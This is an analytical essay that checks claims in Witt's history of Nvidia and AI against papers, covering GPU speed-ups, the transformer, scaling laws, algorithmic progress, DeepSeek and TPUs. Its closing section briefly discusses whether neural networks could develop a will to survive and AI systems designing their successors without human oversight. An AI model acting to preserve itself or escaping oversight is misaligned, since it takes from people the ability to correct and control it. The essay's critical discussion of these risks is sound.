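Witt has called a hundredfold speed-up over CPUs the "key finding" of the AlexNet paper, but Krizhevsky and colleagues never compare their cards with a CPU in it. They write only that large convolutional networks had been "prohibitively expensive" and that GPUs had become powerful enough to train them. They stress their error rates and the importance of depth. Removing any one of the middle layers lowered the accuracy of the network's first guess by about two percentage points. Understanding AI makes a larger claim than Witt, that the cards trained the network "hundreds of times faster" than a CPU could, and it gives no measurement either.

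Intel engineers had disputed such figures two years before the contest, in *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2010). They tuned 14 common calculations for both an Nvidia GTX 280 and a quad-core Intel chip, and found that the GPU was only 2.5 times faster on average. It was 3.9 times faster at matrix multiplication and 2.8 times faster at convolution, the two calculations that matter most for AlexNet, but slower at sorting. Lee and colleagues argue that many of the larger published figures came from comparing tuned GPU code with untuned CPU code.

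All the authors worked for Intel, which had an obvious interest in a low figure for the GPU's speedup. But they favoured the GPU by leaving out the time taken to move data to the card, and their matrix result is close to what you would expect from the two chips' peak speeds. That result also casts doubt on the largest figure from Stanford, since Raina and colleagues used the same model of card. Their CPU had half as many cores as Intel's, so with tuned code the GPU should have been about eight times faster at matrix multiplication. Their maximum speedup was 72 times.

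AlexNet's own speed-up depends on the baseline. The two cards averaged about a trillion operations a second. Intel's quad-core chip managed 94 billion in tuned matrix multiplication, and at that rate the training would have taken about 58 days, roughly ten times as long. A single core of the same chip, running simple code that does one operation at a time, reaches at most 6.4 billion. That is about 150 times slower than the cards, and the training would have taken more than two years. "A hundredfold" is therefore a reasonable description of what a student gained by carefully moving ordinary code to a pair of graphics cards, but it is far too high as a comparison of the chips themselves.

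### The Google cat experiment

In his profile, Witt contrasts Krizhevsky's two cards with a Google project of the same year, which he says needed about 16,000 CPUs to train a network to identify cats. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, used 1,000 machines for three days. Each machine had 16 cores, so the 16,000 were cores, not whole chips.

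The task was also very different, because Google's researchers gave their network 10 million unlabeled frames from YouTube videos to find out whether it would learn to distinguish common objects by itself. One of its units learned to respond to faces. Used as a face detector, that unit was right on 81.7% of the test images, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face". Other units responded to cats and human bodies. The network had a billion weights, about 16 times as many as AlexNet, and did not share them between different parts of the image. Krizhevsky's two cards could not have run this experiment in the same way, because the weights alone would have filled more than half of their combined memory.

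A year later, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) ran a fairer test. In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, they repeated Google's experiment on three machines with four Nvidia cards each. Their network had 1.8 billion weights, and its best face unit scored 88.2% on a similar test. They report that their system could train networks of a billion weights in a couple of days. Bryan Catanzaro, the former Intel intern, was a co-author and by then worked for Nvidia. But Andrew Ng co-wrote both this paper and Google's, and Quoc Le, another co-author of Google's paper, helped to reproduce the results.

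Witt's conclusion therefore still holds, with 12 cards instead of two. But the cards were only part of the reason, because Coates and colleagues also used special networking hardware and changed the neural network's layout to suit the GPUs. When they later trained a network with 11 billion weights, its best units were worse at recognising both faces and cats than the smaller network's best units.

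### Would AI be ten years behind without Nvidia?

Witt's claim that AI would be about ten years behind without Nvidia depends on an assumption about what researchers would have used instead. If they had only CPUs, and these doubled in speed every two years, a fourfold disadvantage, as in Intel's matrix test, would take four years to make up. The tenfold gap between Krizhevsky's two cards and one tuned CPU would take between six and seven years. A ten-year delay implies a gap of about 32 times, and a hundredfold gap would mean a delay of 13 years. Witt's figure therefore roughly follows if one accepts the high estimates of the speed-up and assumes that nobody would have found another way.

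But neural networks could run on graphics cards without CUDA, as Chellapilla's group had shown, and Nvidia's rival ATI, by then part of AMD, sold cards of comparable power. ATI's software for scientists was less convenient, so progress would probably have been slower, but GPUs would still have existed without Nvidia. Another firm might also have put more effort into such software if Nvidia had not already dominated the market.

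Large companies could also combine many CPUs, as Google did, but this was harder for a university because ordinary networks were slow. Coates and colleagues calculate that sending a gigabyte of weights over an ordinary office network takes at least eight seconds. AlexNet's weights fill about a quarter of a gigabyte, so sending them once would take about two seconds, while Krizhevsky's cards finished a training step in about half a second. A group of ordinary computers that exchanged all its weights at every step would have spent most of its time waiting. Google had engineers to work around this problem, and it later designed its own chips for neural networks, after GPUs had helped to show how useful such networks were.

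The strongest case for Nvidia is that its cards were cheap. A GTX 580 cost about $500 at launch. In a year, Krizhevsky could train his network about sixty times in a row, compared with about six on the tuned Intel chip. Much of his work was trial and error, so a student with only a CPU might well have given up before finding a version that won.

DanNet, however, shows that fast chips were not enough. Cireşan's group was winning contests with a convolutional network, CUDA and Nvidia's cards a year before AlexNet, yet most computer vision researchers carried on as before. The main thing missing was a contest large and difficult enough to convince them, and Li provided it. Krizhevsky and colleagues call her data "the essential missing ingredient" in their 2017 epilogue. Without labelled images on this scale, a network with 60 million weights would have overfitted badly, however fast the hardware.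 The sixfold saving from rectified units was also larger than the advantage Intel measured for a GPU over a CPU in matrix multiplication.

A lack of computing power more plausibly delayed AlexNet by a few years than by ten. ImageNet had been available only since 2009, so no amount of computing power could have produced this result much earlier. Krizhevsky and colleagues did expect hardware to matter more from then on, writing that they could improve their results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets".

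## 2013 to 2026: transformers, scaling and the claim that compute drives AI

Bryan Catanzaro, the former Intel intern who had helped repeat Google's cat experiment on 12 graphics cards, persuaded Nvidia to make neural networks its priority. In 2013 he proposed that the company support cuDNN, a library of neural network routines for its GPUs. Nvidia's software team reacted badly, according to *Book review*, so he appealed to Huang. According to the Penguin Random House book, Huang cleared his schedule, spent a weekend reading about AI and came to a later meeting knowing at least as much about neural networks as Catanzaro. Huang called cuDNN the most important project in Nvidia's twenty-year history and told Catanzaro to pick anyone he wanted for his team from the company's eight thousand employees.

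Krizhevsky had to write his own GPU code for convolution, but cuDNN let researchers use Nvidia's without knowing how to program a GPU. Nvidia's engineers reported in 2014 that the library made Caffe, a popular program for training image networks, 36% faster. That is a modest gain, and cuDNN probably mattered more to people who would never have written CUDA code.

Huang announced by email one Friday evening that everything was going to deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers. "By Monday morning, we were an AI company," Greg Estes, a vice president, told Witt. That may be true of Nvidia's plans, but games remained its largest business by sales until the financial year that ended in January 2023.

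### The transformer

Eight researchers at Google published the transformer in 2017, in *Attention Is All You Need*, and tested it mainly on translation. In Witt's account, one of them reasoned that if more data would give better results, the structure that processed it should be as simple as possible. The team disabled parts of the program to find out what each contributed, and to their surprise the core ran even better. Noam Shazeer, one of the eight, cut the code so far that Witt describes it as barely more than twenty lines. That count can only refer to the core operation, called attention. The published network had six layers for reading a sentence and six for writing the translation, and each combined attention with fully connected layers.

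Attention lets a network revise its description of one word using the words around it. In "The cat slept because it was tired", for example, the network has to connect "it" with "cat". The program represents each word as a list of numbers and multiplies that list by three tables of learned weights. This gives three new lists: a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys determine how much one word affects another, and values carry the information that passes between them. The formula is

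Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are tables of the queries, keys and values, with one row per word, and d is the number of entries in each key. QKᵀ compares every query with every key by multiplying their entries in pairs and adding the products to get a score. Softmax turns each word's scores into positive weights that add up to one. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total.

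Suppose d is 4, and the query for "it" scores 4 with the key for "cat" and 0 with the key for "slept". Dividing by √4 gives 2 and 0. Since e² is about 7.4 and e⁰ is 1, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12 if we ignore the other words. The new list for "it" is 0.88 times the value of "cat" plus 0.12 times the value of "slept". Without the division, the weights would be 0.98 and 0.02. Real keys have dozens of entries, so their undivided scores can be large enough to give one word nearly all the weight. Softmax is almost flat at such scores, so it weakens the error signal as tanh does.

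Most neural networks for language were recurrent at the time. They read a text one word at a time and kept a running summary:

new summary = f(W × old summary + U × current word)

W and U are tables of weights. The program has to process each text in order, so it cannot calculate the summary at word 1,000 until it has finished the previous 999. GPUs did speed up recurrent networks, because the program can process many texts at the same time.

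During training, a transformer can work on all 1,000 positions of a 1,000-word text at once, because it keeps no running summary and the whole text is already available. Most of this work is multiplying large matrices. A mask hides the later words from each position so that the network cannot copy the answer, and one pass gives 1,000 predictions to learn from. However, attention compares every word with every other, so the text needs about a million comparisons, and doubling its length quadruples that number. A trained transformer also loses much of the advantage of parallel processing when it writes, because it needs each new word before it can calculate the next. Google's researchers trained their largest translation model in three and a half days on eight Nvidia cards.

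Recurrent language models were already predicting the next word before the transformer. Witt's book wrongly gives the impression that earlier networks tried to build whole sentences or paragraphs, and that predicting one word at a time was the transformer's innovation. Of the 230 language models that Anson Ho and colleagues collected for *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), 127 were not transformers, and most of those were recurrent. The transformer made it much easier to train models on this task in parallel.

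According to Witt, Google's managers did not see the transformer's value. Illia Polosukhin, another of the eight, recalls being told that Google could not launch anything that didn't "fit into the search box". All eight had left Google by 2023. In *Jensen Huang, from hero to zero*, Cellan-Jones (2026) also takes from the book that Google at first failed to see the transformer's significance. But Google released a transformer called BERT in 2018 and was using it to interpret search queries a year later, so its managers evidently did see a use for the design, at least within search.

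OpenAI moved faster towards a general-purpose text generator. Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, told Witt that the transformer's advantage over recurrent networks was clear to him "literally the next day". OpenAI switched to transformers at once and released its first GPT model in June 2018.

### How far brute force goes

Witt's general lesson from this history is that the more computing power developers use, the smarter the computer gets. He told EconTalk that AI is "a brute force problem" and "basically linear". In the ordinary sense of "linear", doubling the compute would double the improvement.

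Jared Kaplan, a physicist working with OpenAI, and his colleagues published the best-known test of this relationship in 2020, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained transformers of many sizes and measured the loss, a number that falls as a model gets better at predicting the next word. With a good choice of model size and data, they found that

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. A loss of 3.00 would fall to 2.67, and another tenfold increase in compute would bring it to 2.38. The second improvement is slightly smaller than the first and takes ten times as much extra compute. To halve the loss, a developer would need 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. The relationship is a straight line only on a graph with logarithmic axes, where each step to the right multiplies the compute. Witt may have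 had such graphs in mind.

Kaplan's formula is now mainly of historical interest. Training a transformer takes about six operations per weight for each token, a word or piece of a word, so a developer with ten times the compute can use more weights, more text or both. Kaplan's team recommended about 5.5 times the weights and 1.8 times the text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at Google's DeepMind found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed the company's earlier Gopher, which used roughly the same compute but had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

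Part of the loss also can't be eliminated, because nobody can predict text perfectly. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) subtract an estimate of that part and find that the rest shrinks by about 19% with each tenfold increase in compute. This is better than 11%, but the improvement is still not linear.

Loss is only a rough guide to what people mean by "smart". Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, instead placed 179 models on a single scale of capability using their scores on 38 sets of test questions and tasks. They modelled the relationship as

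capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where b represents the quality of the methods and k is about 0.168. With unchanged methods, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 points. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so closing that gap with compute alone would take about 500 times as much.

Witt's word fits better if smartness means how long a task a model can finish, measured by the time a person would need. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula in which task length grows exponentially with capability. By that formula, ten times the compute lets a model finish tasks about four times as long. Returns still diminish on this measure, but much more slowly.

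### Better methods, and who can use them

Better methods appear to account for slightly more than half of the leading models' progress, which counts against the claim that compute drives AI. The leading models have gained about 0.55 points a year. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods alone add about 0.3 points a year, which means that reaching a given capability takes about a sixth of the training compute it took a year earlier. Growth in compute can explain most of the rest. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute of notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year, which would add about 0.24 points.

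This division is very uncertain because the estimate of k comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models each. Depending on the family and the statistical error, the annual saving could range from none to fiftyfold.

Better methods had earlier reduced the compute needed to train image networks. Hernandez and Brown found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) that by 2019 developers could match AlexNet with 44 times less compute. With that reduction, Krizhevsky's two GPUs could have finished training in about three hours instead of five to six days.

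For language models, the 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues estimated a 22,000-fold saving in compute between 2012 and 2023. To find out where it came from, Gundlach and colleagues trained small transformers with improvements removed one at a time, and compared them with recurrent networks. At small scale, the improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold saving altogether. Many overlapped, so the combined saving was only 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

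The transformer's advantage, by contrast, grew with scale. The recurrent network needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the compute budgets of 2023 and estimated that an early transformer had about a 352-fold advantage. Switching from Kaplan's recommendations to Chinchilla's adds another 3.7-fold gain, and it also helps mainly at large scale. Together, the two changes account for 88% of the gains that the team could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

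Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the idea with invented numbers. A new method might save 10% of the compute in a small training run but quadruple the efficiency of a run 100,000 times larger. A laboratory with few chips would see almost no benefit and might discard the method.

These findings support Witt, though he did not make this argument. If the best methods work only at scale, compute makes much of the algorithmic progress possible, and a shortage of chips could slow that progress as well as growth in compute. Gundlach and colleagues also show how much the measured gain depends on the baseline. The same series of models improves in efficiency by 63% a year relative to recurrent networks, but not at all relative to ordinary transformers. Their largest transformer had 29 million weights, less than half as many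 as AlexNet, so the 352-fold figure relies on a very long extrapolation. Their total also still differs from the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5.

Better data may fill some of that gap. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined the public training methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better text made training 12 times more efficient, and better models 3.7 times. These runs were also small, so they could easily have missed methods that work only at scale.

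Kaplan became chief science officer of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he now writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and he says outsiders have usually overestimated the figure. If so, they have credited compute with gains that came from better methods.

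Yet Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The two statements fit together because researchers use chips to test ideas as well as to train the final model. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling both inputs doubles the rate of progress, but doubling compute alone raises it by only 37%. The exponents are assumptions, but it is hard to dispute that researchers without chips cannot find out which of their ideas work. Witt is therefore right that compute matters enormously, but calling the progress "brute force" leaves out about half of what happened.

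### DeepSeek and Google's chips

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, which would cost about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token, which greatly reduces the computation needed. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value as shareholders worried that developers would need fewer of its chips.

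DeepSeek's result shows the value of better methods, but it is poor evidence that compute had stopped mattering. The company trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia chips, and the $5.6 million figure excluded its earlier research and experiments. Cheaper training can also increase demand for chips by making more uses worthwhile. By the time of Witt's EconTalk interview in March 2026, Nvidia was worth more than $4 trillion.

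Google's tensor processing units, or TPUs, are stronger evidence against the view that Nvidia in particular drives AI. Google began using these chips in its data centres in 2015. The first had a grid of 256 by 256 multiply-and-add units that passed numbers directly to their neighbours, so the chip rarely had to fetch them from memory. It could do little except neural-network arithmetic, but did that very efficiently. Google later trained its Gemini models on TPUs.

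Witt told EconTalk that many AI developers now use TPUs, but that Nvidia was for a long time "the only game in town". The latter is roughly true of developers who bought chips, because CUDA tied their code to Nvidia, but not of Google. He also said Nvidia's competitors were five or ten years behind, which is hard to reconcile with Google training leading models on its own chips. Compute could still be essential to AI if developers did not need Nvidia.

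### Heavy industry and its limits

Witt describes the transformer as a funnel that distils intelligence from huge amounts of data. In his view, it turned AI into something like heavy industry, with giant barns full of Nvidia equipment running day and night. He compares data centres to oil refineries, and Huang calls them "AI factories".

By simple arithmetic, Krizhevsky's two cards would need about three million years to do 10²⁶ operations, while a hundred thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40% of peak speed, would take about a month. The chips alone would draw 70 megawatts.

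Running a finished model also takes compute. Tillman (2026) explains in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that models can often do better on a task when they use more compute on it. Some now keep improving even when they use far more compute on a task than they ever used on a single task in training. This supports Witt's claim that demand for AI is "functionally unlimited", since even a finished model can use more chips.

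But it also makes his thesis unsettling, because if more compute always brings more intelligence, and customers always want more, developers have no obvious point at which to stop. Diminishing returns make each step more expensive but don't set a limit.

Huang does not share this worry. In the 2023 profile, he told Witt that AI only processes data. The book goes further and reports that he saw no risk in AI at all, or in Witt's word, "Zero." A podcast description, *The Man Behind the World's Most Coveted Microchip* (2025), extends this claim to superintelligence, which would make Huang's position more specific than the remark about data does. When Witt raised the dangers in their last interview for the book, Huang shouted at him.

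Huang's reply is true but proves little, because software that flies an aircraft also only processes data. Roberts offered a better argument for Huang's side on EconTalk. People feared that the steam engine, electricity and the computer would leave them without work, and so far things have turned out well. This argument applies to fears about jobs, but not to the concern of Hinton and Sutskever, who, according to the book, think advanced AI could threaten human survival.

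Witt told EconTalk that the disagreement comes down to how people see a neural network. An economist sees a tool that raises productivity and helps cure disease, while a biologist might see a new kind of organism. New organisms have sometimes destroyed existing life. Algae filled the air with oxygen and killed most of the life of their time, and early humans wiped out many large animals. Huang accepts that biology inspired neural networks but regards them as tools. Witt thinks the answer depends on whether they can sustain themselves and develop a will to survive.

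An obvious weakness of the analogy is that companies decide which networks to train and copy, whereas algae reproduced on their own. That difference would shrink if AI systems began to design their successors by themselves, which Kaplan says developers must not allow without human oversight. Kaplan was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and not cross each limit until they were better able to understand and monitor their models.

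A fixed cap on training compute would weaken as methods improved. If the sixfold annual saving continued, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train this year would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ next year. Loss measures such improvements in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. But Kaplan points out that it does not measure improvements in the later stage, when developers use reinforcement learning to teach the model to solve science problems and write code.
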